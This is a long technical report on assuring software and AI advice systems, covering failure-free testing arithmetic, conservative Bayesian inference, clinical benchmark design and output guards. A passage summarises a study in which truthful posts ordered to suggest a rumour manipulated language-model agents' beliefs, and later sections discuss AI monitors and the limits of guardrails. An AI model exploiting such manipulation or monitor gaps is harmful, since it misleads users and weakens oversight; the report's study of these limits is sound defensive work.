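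Such records can show that the planned checks took place and that qualified people did them, but it is much harder to infer a failure rate from them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter development methods for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that its users still did not agree on how reliable a system must be if its developers have followed those methods. They argue that good practice instead supports the claim that the software may contain no faults at all. This can be useful, but it isn't the same as evidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

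### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Engineers look for faults by testing a system with inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as extreme settings. To estimate how often the system fails, they use statistical testing, in which they choose inputs at random in the proportions that occur in real use. These proportions are part of the system's operational profile, which also includes the conditions of use. Statistical testing supports numerical claims about reliability more directly than any other evidence available before release.

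Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability p, and that the result of one test has no influence on the next. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an over-delivery that should set off the pump's alarm. The probability of passing one test is 1 − p, so the probability of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The engineers want to claim that the failure probability is below p with confidence C, for example 95%. They therefore need enough tests that a system with a failure probability of p or worse would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

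(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest number of tests is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 tests. For 99% confidence it is 4,603. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, round these to 3,000 and 4,600. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so engineers can use 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

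The 95% means that a system failing at least once in 1,000 demands would pass all these tests at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of tests passed without a failure. If the pump's sensor passed all 400 bench tests, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in 134 over-deliveries. If all 30 nurses in the mock ward responded in time, the limit is 9.5%, so almost one nurse in ten might still respond too late. A single successful demonstration shows only, at the same confidence, that the system fails less than 95% of the time.

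### What must hold for the formula to apply

The tests must reflect real use. Suppose nine in ten demands in real use are easy, and a system never fails on those but fails on one in twenty of the rest. Its true failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. If the testers use only easy demands, the system will pass all 3,000 tests, and the formula will support a failure probability below 0.001, which is a fifth of the true figure.

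To notice every failure, the testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each result is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For the pump's alarm, a microphone may be enough. If an oracle misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 apparent successes support an upper limit of 0.002 on the probability of failure, rather than 0.001. An oracle that always misses one type of failure is worse, because no number of tests will reveal that type.

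The system must stay the same throughout testing. If it fails on test 2,500, engineers will normally find and repair the fault, but they then have a new version and must start counting passes again. The earlier passes may still be encouraging, but the repair could have introduced another fault.

Finally, the failure probability must stay constant and each test must be independent of the others. These assumptions are reasonable for a reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after each use, but less so for software that carries information from one use to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux operating system deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so even restarting it doesn't return it to a fixed state.

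### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The number of tests grows in proportion to the reliability that engineers want to show. At one test a minute, the times for 95% confidence are:

| Failure probability per demand | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 6 years |
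| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per ten billion hours. If the system just met this target, engineers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

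Engineers could instead fit a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as they removed past bugs, and use it to predict the rate after the next repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. According to the curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

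Faster computers now let engineers run very large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation and the oracle, which judges the test results, are trustworthy. If the oracle misses one kind of failure, a billion tests can give a precise estimate that leaves out that kind. They also stress that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. A simple protection system that acts once a year is a much easier case than a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second.

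### Operating experience

Records from real use include situations that no tester thought of, and a successful product builds up far more hours of use than any laboratory could. The arithmetic used for tests also applies to these hours. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that engineers need about 300 million failure-free hours to claim, with 95% confidence, that a product fails less than once per 100 million hours.

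Reliability figures calculated from such records hold only if future inputs occur with exactly the same frequencies as past ones, though many developers would like to "put in the numbers" without checking this. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. That is more than the formula requires for the client's reliability target, but Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument because it depends on this condition.

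The paper uses an example to show why similar input frequencies are not enough. A piece of software has a maintenance mode, and when a particular combination of inputs switches it on, the software stops doing its normal job. Earlier customers never sent that combination, so the record contains no failures from it. The new product occasionally sends it, and the software then fails, even though all the other inputs match the record.

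Much operating experience would fail this strict standard, and Ladkin and Littlewood say they cannot see how anyone could meet it for a typical operating system. It still seems reasonable to treat a long, clean record as some support for a claim. That support depends on a judgement, which the formula cannot provide, about how closely the new use resembles the old one.

The record must also include all the failures, but many go unreported in ordinary use. A nurse who finds a frozen pump, for example, may restart it without reporting the fault. A record also applies only to the version of the system on which it was collected. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February, that the code had been fine for months,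 and that the latest release had changed only data.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before testing starts, assessors usually know something about a system. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) list successful use elsewhere, careful analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process as grounds for prior beliefs. Assessors can use Bayesian inference to update these beliefs with test results, but in its usual form they must say how likely every possible failure probability is, which few experts can do with any confidence.

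Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005." The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement is worst for the claim.

Let y be the stated limit, here 0.0005, and x the remaining doubt, here 0.01. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system always fails if the assessor is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

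y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

which is 0.010495. This is about 21 times the limit that the assessor was 99% sure of, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To claim a failure probability of 0.001 on prior belief alone, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that it is below 0.0001.

A few tests change the result considerably, because 50 passes in a row show that the system doesn't fail every time. The worst remaining possibility is that the assessor was wrong and the system fails about once in 50 demands, since such a system would still pass 50 tests in a row more than a third of the time. With that possibility included, the probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573, close to the original limit of 0.0005.

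This figure never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor has given no reason to believe anything better. It can fall below that if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find it easier to justify such a probability for a simple, formally verified system than to justify a claim that a complex system fails extremely rarely.

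The method makes the assessor's doubts visible, but its inputs are still judgements, so an assessor who starts out overconfident will get a result that is too favourable. The result is also conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad note that the worst-case beliefs for one claim, such as a limit on the failure probability, may not be the worst for another, such as that the system will survive the next 1,000 demands.

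### When tests are correlated

Inputs often arrive in related sequences, so failures and successes come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. Similarly, a test programme that happens to stay in easy conditions will produce a run of successes.

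*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between tests with two numbers: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and results tend to cluster if λ is greater than x. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every test repeats the result of the first, so the system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. If it fails on one demand in 10,000, that probability is 0.9999 for ten tests or ten million, and ten million passes provide no more evidence than one.

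Few real tests are as closely linked as that, but an assessor can seldom rule out correlation completely. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who is only 5% confident that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that their results cluster. From the assessor's beliefs, they calculated the lowest possible confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero.

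A long run of perfect test results could reduce confidence in a system, because even a fairly reliable system should fail eventually. If a system fails once in 20,000 demands and the tests are independent, it has almost no chance of passing a million in a row. An unreliable system could pass a million tests if they all repeated one easy case. The longer the perfect run, the more plausible it becomes, by comparison, that the system is unreliable and the tests are repetitive.

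The conclusion changes if the software may be free of faults, since that would also explain a run of tests with no failures. If an assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and 5% confident that the tests are positively correlated, the formula in Salako and Zhao's paper on possibly correlated tests gives a worst-case confidence that levels off at about 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. Further passes can't raise it above that level, because they are equally likely under both explanations.

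These are worst cases, and an assessor with good evidence that the tests are independent need not accept them. They are useful for deciding when to stop adding tests and start examining the existing ones. Engineers can compare the test inputs with records of real use, or introduce a fault to check that the oracle detects it.

### Why engineers want to understand the design

Any test programme covers a small fraction of the situations a system may meet. To extend the results to the rest, engineers need a reason to think the system will behave the same way there. Suppose the pump's alarm compares the flow with a threshold of 20% above the set rate. Engineers who know this can test just above and just below the threshold and learn most of what they need. If they don't know how the alarm works, passes at 21% and 25% give little evidence about 23%.

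Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance for critical software generally rests on a strong understanding of how the software works and interacts with its surroundings. They think random testing without this understanding gives very low confidence. To show the advantage of a design argument, they use the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer could try to calculate that the necessary arrangement of material is very unlikely, but showing that the core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion is much more convincing.

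Engineers who understand how a system fails can also add protection where it is needed, such as a simple monitor that shuts the system down when a measurement leaves its safe range, or a backup built in a different way. If two protection systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume independence, even when separate teams built the systems. Engineers have to know the designs to find a shared sensor or a requirement that both teams misread in the same way.

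When the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was being licensed in Britain in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the one-in-1,000 figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

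Developers' understanding of their own system can also be mistaken. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals and that they had tried to avoid such dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. The assessors had used the developers' account of the design to decide what to test, and the test showed that the account was wrong.

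### What each form of evidence depends on

Shaw observes that software engineers still have no systematic way to compare assurance methods, and proposes a "field guide" describing what each method requires and how much confidence it gives. Much of the comparison depends on five preconditions, which are generally easier to meet for a pump than for written advice.

| Form of evidence | Specification | Fixed item under test | Known operational profile | Independent checks | Observable failure |
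|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and review | States what reviewers should compare the product with | The reviewed version is the one released | Helps reviewers judge which faults matter | Reviewers are not the authors | Reviewers can recognise a fault by reading or looking |
| Hazard analysis | States what the system is meant to do | The analysed design is the one built | Conditions of use are known, though not their exact frequencies | Outsiders challenge the list of hazards | Analysts can describe the harm and how it would arise |
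| Static analysis and formal proof | Is precise enough for a tool or a proof | The analysed program is the one that runs | Not needed if the analysis covers every input | Someone else checks the specification and the tools | Any failure that matters breaks a stated rule |
| Demonstration | Defines the task and what counts as success | The system shown is the one delivered | The chosen task is typical of real use | Someone else sets the conditions | Witnesses can see whether the task succeeded |
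| Statistical testing | Defines the correct result for every test | Nothing changes during or after the tests | Test inputs occur as often as in real use | The oracle does not share the system's errors | The oracle detects every failure |
| Development records | Sets out the planned process | Records identify the exact version | Not needed | An outside auditor can check the records | Missed or failed steps leave a trace |
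| Operating experience | Defines what counts as a failure | The version stays the same, or engineers reassess each change | Future use matches past use | Someone other than the seller examines the reports | Users notice and report every failure |

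## What has to be claimed about advice, and where the usual evidence stops

An assurance case needs a claim that some observation could show to be false. "The advice is good" is too vague, because one person may mean that AI Consult's comments contain no medical errors, and another that patients do better when clinicians read them. A testable claim is "When the notes record a penicillin allergy and the clinician enters amoxicillin, a red alert appears before the patient leaves the room," which would be false if even one such patient left without the alert.

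Claims about advice need a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings, whereas a general-purpose language model could face any task in any setting. They suggest looking for hazards by imagining how someone incompetent or malicious would do the same job. A careless colleague commenting on a clinician's notes could cause harm in at least seven ways.

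| Hazard | Example in the clinic | A claim it would make false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | The comment gives an adult dose for a child | Every dose suits the patient's age and weight |
| Omission | A comment on a sudden headache suggests migraine and never mentions a possible bleed in the brain | Comments on sudden headaches always raise a possible bleed |
| Misplaced emphasis | The comment discusses a missing weight at length and mentions chest pain last | The most dangerous problem comes first |
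| Unwarranted certainty | "This is a viral infection", when the notes fit pneumonia equally well | A comment calls a diagnosis settled only if the notes rule out dangerous alternatives |
| True facts joined into a false conclusion | A rash followed a new tablet, so the comment blames the tablet, but the patient has measles | A comment names a cause only if the notes support the link |
| Advice that comes too late | A warning appears after the patient has collected the medicine | Warnings appear before the clinician settles the prescription |
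| Sound advice, wrong for this reader | "Consider meningitis" prompts a specialist to test at once, but a new clinician takes it as a remote possibility | Clinicians understand the urgency that the comment is meant to convey |

Important information can be missing because nobody asked for it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells an AI triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the tool does not ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up. A reviewer comparing this answer with what she typed would find no misreading. A clinician in the room is more likely to ask, but one who already suspects migraine may leave the sudden onset out of the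 notes.

Missing information should also make advice less certain. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which model responses indicated that a decision was not yet possible in 5.2% of cases with a complete history. When the researchers cut the information to a fifth, the figure rose only to 13.8%.

Checking each statement separately does not prevent true statements from leading to a false conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, selected truthful posts about real news events, ordered them to suggest a rumour, and showed them to language models. For example, the posts reported that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died. Models concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes. Twelve of the 14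 models accepted such claims more than 65% of the time, and acceptance stayed above 50% after another model reviewed the same posts. Clinical notes are not written to mislead, so they would probably cause fewer such errors, but they also list events in an order that can suggest a cause.

Some errors do far more harm than others, so a total error count is a poor basis for a safety claim. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors, 11 of which reviewers judged harmful. Mistral Large made 114, of which they judged 37 harmful. On this evidence o3 was still safer, but Mistral Large made only about three times as many harmful errors, compared with nearly seven times as many errors overall.

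### Which preconditions fail

A test needs a specification that separates good answers from bad ones, and most advice has no complete specification. Clinical guidelines come close to being one. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 AI recommendations on breathing support. They judged that 95% followed the guidelines, but agreed with only 65%. Six cases lacked clinically important information, and three had incorrect content in the explanation. The sample is small, but it shows how advice can follow a guideline and still be inadequate.

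Experts can judge the text directly instead, but they may not agree. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected ratings of 240 AI responses to military and maritime scenarios. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the raters scored between 0.04 and 0.23, depending on the quality being rated. They agreed more about whether a response was plausible or gave clear actions than about whether it made its assumptions and sources clear. The figures are rough because different people rated different items, but ratings this inconsistent could not support a precise failure rate.

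Statistical testing also needs inputs in the proportions that occur in real use. People can describe the same problem in unlimited ways, and testers tend to choose tidy descriptions. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covered only cases in which the system's confidence passed a threshold; in the others, the match rate was 87.0%. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. The result may be right for the patients it covers, but it cannot support a claim about all clinic patients.

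With so many possible inputs, a system can have an enormous number of rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Phil Koopman, in which one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing those faults makes the first system almost perfect, while the second still fails about 99% as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to behave more like the second.

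Test results apply to the version tested, but suppliers change their models. Yorke requested a model by its alias, a general name that the supplier can point to a newer version. A set of repeat runs came five months after the main experiment, so Yorke could not tell whether differences between the two came from the settings or from changes over time. An organisation can request a dated version where the supplier offers one, but it will have to repeat its tests when the supplier retires that version.

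Bad advice is often hard to detect from its outcomes. The woman with the headache may collapse at home, and the triage tool's developer may never hear of it. Bad advice can also cause no visible harm. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of encounters contained a harmful AI recommendation. Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, yet a follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients. An operating record that counted only injuries would have shown no failures.

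The effect of a text depends on its reader. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* notes that common scoring schemes count anything not in the source document as an error. Patients need these additions because the source is too technical for them to understand without explanation.

Expert readers can also misinterpret correct information. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine. Several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was at fault, but the pilots did not change their minds, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI co-pilot would have to recognise the pilots' false belief as well as the engine fault.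 A score for the text alone would not show whether the co-pilot had done so.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Engineers disagree about how to use a component that meets so few of these preconditions. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) would treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside, which they call "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI". Nobody understands how a language model works internally well enough to extend test results to untested situations, so they want confidence to come from parts of the system that engineers do understand.

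*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) illustrates the approach with a car. AI runs the adaptive cruise control, and a simple system based on radar or laser sensors brakes to prevent a collision if the AI makes a mistake. The AI's mistakes then make the cruise control unreliable without making the car dangerous, so the manufacturer needs much weaker evidence about the AI. The AI could even continue learning on the road, because the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

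Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to physical systems and leave out how people interact with AI. Advice is harder to safeguard because no sensor measures whether a paragraph is misleading, whereas a car's radar can measure the distance to an obstacle regardless of the AI's output. The car can also brake as a reasonable fallback. AI Consult's obvious fallback is to show nothing, which a clinician may take as a sign that all is well.

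Other developers try to make the model itself trustworthy through further training, human feedback, written principles and built-in filters. A well-trained model may avoid overconfident or badly judged advice that no external rule describes, and each improvement can reach every organisation that uses the model. External guards can also raise false alarms, and Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor discards any output it does not classify as acceptable, even when the AI is right.

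Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and that such training seems "rather effective", but they object that nobody can show how effective it will be in a given use. A filter inside the model relies on the same interpretation of the situation as the answer does, so if the model misreads the notes, the filter probably will too. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they also called language models "completely unpredictable" because these systems had no model of the world. That description has become less accurate as models have improved, but the objection about shared misreadings does not depend on it.

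Some organisations already treat the model as untrusted. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gives the example of the head of AI services on a national government's digital platform. Under this approach, the AI that checks outputs should have different developers, training and architecture from the AI that produces them. According to the paper, this is expensive because it requires duplicate models and more complex infrastructure.

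### When the guard has to understand language

A conventional program can check a dose against a table, but it cannot check whether a comment puts the right problem first. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking a language model is likely to involve more AI. An AI guard then needs evidence of its own, and much of that evidence is subject to the same difficulties.

One way to limit the AI's role is to have it translate the text into formal logic, which a conventional program can check. The translation is the weak step, and if it is wrong, even a flawless checker gives false assurance. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), AI translations into a language for describing plans had correct syntax 96.1% of the time but the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Translations into a logic that describes the order of events had the correct meaning 44.4% to 86.1%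 of the time, depending on how the researchers handled ambiguity.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to test the translation from English into logic. An AI turns a statement into logic, turns the logic back into English, and turns that English into logic again. A conventional program then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In tests on two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check catches some mistranslations, but a model that mistranslates a word the same way each time could still pass.

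For some rules, no guard can be perfect, even if the guard is an AI. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether the rule forbids any given text.

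If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build the algorithm, which searches for a prompt that can produce the text in question and then checks whether the guard blocks it. No such algorithm exists for idealised rules about whether a statement is true or what a program will do when it runs. Any guard for those rules must make infinitely many errors, because finitely many could be fixed with a list of corrections, producing the impossible algorithm.

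The theorem does not show how often a guard errs in practice. Exact enforcement also remains possible in principle when texts have a maximum length, and AI Consult's comments could have one. Still, Amer and colleagues seem right to recommend stating a tolerated error rate, for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain kind of output. They also warn that blocking more text is not automatically safer. A filter that removed every uncertain comment in the clinic would also remove "this could be a bleed."

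### Matching the evidence to the AI's role

An organisation does not have to treat everything a model produces in the same way. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides a job into units of work and asks what the AI contributes to each and what would justify accepting it. AI can contribute in three ways. (Two further types, D and E, cover work that stays with conventional software or with people.)

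| Type | How an output is accepted | Evidence needed | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verifier | A conventional program checks each output against a written rule | The program applies the rule correctly, and the rule captures the real requirement | Every accepted output satisfies the written rule |
| B: statistics | A score decides which outputs to accept, using a threshold set on a sample that experts have marked | A recurring set of cases, a fixed model version, reliable marking and monitoring for change | With stated confidence, the error rate among accepted outputs is below a limit |
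| C: human judgement | An authorised person accepts an AI draft, or decides with AI material as advice | The person's identity and authority, with a record of the decision, the reasons and the AI's contribution | An identifiable person with authority made the decision |

Type A suits narrow parts of advice, such as whether a dose falls within a published range. The program can check every comment, so the model's reliability does not matter. The program does not check whether that range is right for the patient.

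Type B uses the same arithmetic as failure-free testing. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, an organisation needs 299 accepted outputs without an error. If the threshold accepts only 60% of outputs, experts must mark about 500 to get 299 accepted ones. DSIT's Consult might qualify, because a large consultation contains many similar replies and officials could mark a random sample. The result would not apply to a consultation on another subject or to a new version of the model. Agreement between several models cannot replace the marked sample, because the models may make the same errors.

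Even a low error rate does not show that the AI improves on the existing process. Let q be the error rate of the existing process on the cases that the threshold accepts, and η the rate at which accepted AI outputs break the written rule. Let γ be the rate at which they satisfy the rule but miss the real requirement. If the rejected cases go as well as they did before, Tan shows that the increase in the share of correct results is at least

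P(accept) × (q − η − γ)

Suppose officials mislabel 10% of all replies, but only 2% of the easy ones that the threshold accepts. If η is 1% and γ is 1.5%, the bracket comes to −0.5%, so the formula does not establish a gain. Comparing the AI's 1% with the officials' 10% would be misleading, because the 10% includes replies that the threshold does not accept.

AI Consult's comments mostly belong to Type C, because the clinician decides what to do. Tan's guarantee for this type is purely procedural and does not cover whether the decision is correct, or whether it is better than the one the clinician would have made alone, which Tan regards as a question for empirical research. A complete record could show who decided to send home a patient with a bleed, but it would not make that decision less likely.

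Tan tried the framework on a 17-unit structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. Only one unit was Type A, an AI-written program that generated the part's geometry and passed all 23 checks. None was Type B, because the job was a one-off. Ten were Type C, and conventional software handled the other six. So even in engineering, with its exact measurements, more than half the units relied on human judgement.

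The trial also shows why it helps to fix the rules in advance. The calculated stress in one part of the wing was 246.5 megapascals, far below the metal's limit of 469. But the same calculation on a coarser grid had given 182.6, a difference of 25.9% of the finer-grid figure. The rules allowed only 5%, so Tan referred the result to human judgement instead of passing it. This was a single run by the framework's author, who also made the judgements, so it provides little evidence of how well other people would apply the method.

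Dividing advice among the types creates a new risk that part of it goes unchecked. For example, if a program checks the doses, a clinician may look only at the diagnosis, and nobody may ask whether the medicine is safe in pregnancy. Tan therefore requires evidence that the separate checks together cover the whole requirement. The maker of the infusion pump lacked this evidence because it had no subclaim that a nurse would hear the alarm.

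## Testing the text of the advice

Before releasing an advice system, developers test the text it produces. They collect questions, decide what a good answer to each should contain, run the system and score the results. They may also repeat the questions, reword them and check the answers for omissions. Their choices at each stage can change the score considerably.

### Choosing cases and reference answers

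In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of medical advice, starting from 4,356 written requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Three physicians sampled requests from ten specialties and chose 149 candidate cases with enough detail and clinical importance. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty, each approved by every specialist who reviewed it.

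Real requests contain the gaps and distractions that exam questions usually leave out, but the specialists still tidied these, making small changes to the recommendations or adding missing details in 61% of cases. The set also contains equal numbers of cases from each specialty, which doesn't match the mix in any clinic. The error rate on these cases therefore can't be taken as the error rate in a clinic.

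Medical advice rarely has a single right answer, so the reference for each case is a list of possible actions. The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a urine test. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A good answer should include actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less. Actions rated in between count neither for nor against an answer.

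The three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. The people who rated military and maritime advice for Nias and colleagues agreed far less, although the two studies measured agreement differently. It is probably easier to agree on whether to order a urine test than on whether a whole response makes its assumptions clear. The list may also be missing an important action if none of the eight models suggested it, and the test can't then penalise a system for leaving it out.

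### Looking for omissions

With such a list, testers can count omissions as well as wrong recommendations. Wu and colleagues treat leaving out an action rated 9 as seriously as recommending one rated 1. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who checked only what the advice said would have missed most of them.

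The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It would have got a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong statements, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system they tested.

To capture both kinds of error, they calculate precision, the share of a system's recommendations that experts consider appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends. Both give more weight to errors that could do more harm. The overall score, called F1, combines them:

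F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system can't get a high F1 by saying little, because its recall would be low. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

These figures probably overstate what a doctor would miss. Another language model scored the advice and often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would arrange without a reminder. The harm figures also describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete.

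Omissions can be concentrated in a few situations. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in clinical advice from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while Claude Opus averaged 0. An average over all 60 scenarios would hide this. The benchmark has only one response per model for 42 of the scenarios, so those scores could be quite different on another run.

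Test cases also lose their value if a model has seen the answers. Wu and colleagues published some cases and kept the rest private. To see whether this split would reveal memorising, they gave two models the published answers. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main test showed this pattern.

### Running the same question again

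Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run may not be typical. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) measured the effect of this on a task similar to what DSIT's Consult tool does. They gave eight models the same 100 pieces of customer feedback, asked for the main themes, and repeated each request ten times.

Their main measure is theme churn. If two runs return K₁ and K₂ themes, of which M match in meaning, then

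churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Two lists of five themes with only two in common have a churn of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Average churn was 0.62 for Claude Fable 5, 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An official who ran such a tool twice could get two rather different ideas of what the public cares about.

The exact figures depend on how similar two theme names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs, Fable 5's churn was 0.55 under the standard rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one. Even 0.36 seems high for a list that will go into a report.

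With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, using a fixed list of themes reduced churn from 0.77 to 0.10. The system looked up themes that an earlier step had already assigned to each record, and the counts for matching themes didn't change. Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the list might bring the instability back. They measured stability, not correctness, so the fixed list could be a poor one.

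### Changing the wording

Users describe the same problem in different ways. For each medical case, specialists working with Wu and colleagues chose ten changes that should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored lower on the resulting 1,000 variants than on the original cases.

Testers can report this sensitivity by counting a question as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did so with sets of checked paraphrases and found that scores fell well below ordinary accuracy, because models often answered one version correctly and failed on another. The stricter count seems more informative for an advice system, because a user normally asks once and can't know which wording would have worked.

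### One model in eight configurations

The instructions that surround a question can matter as much as its wording. Yorke tested this with GPT-4o, the model Penda chose for AI Consult. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. The reference answers were the topics human coders had already assigned.

Yorke compared eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. The baseline gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples. Others left out the examples, required reasoning before the label, added the historical period or the speaker's party, or allowed free-text answers. Yorke also ran the baseline five more times unchanged.

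| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
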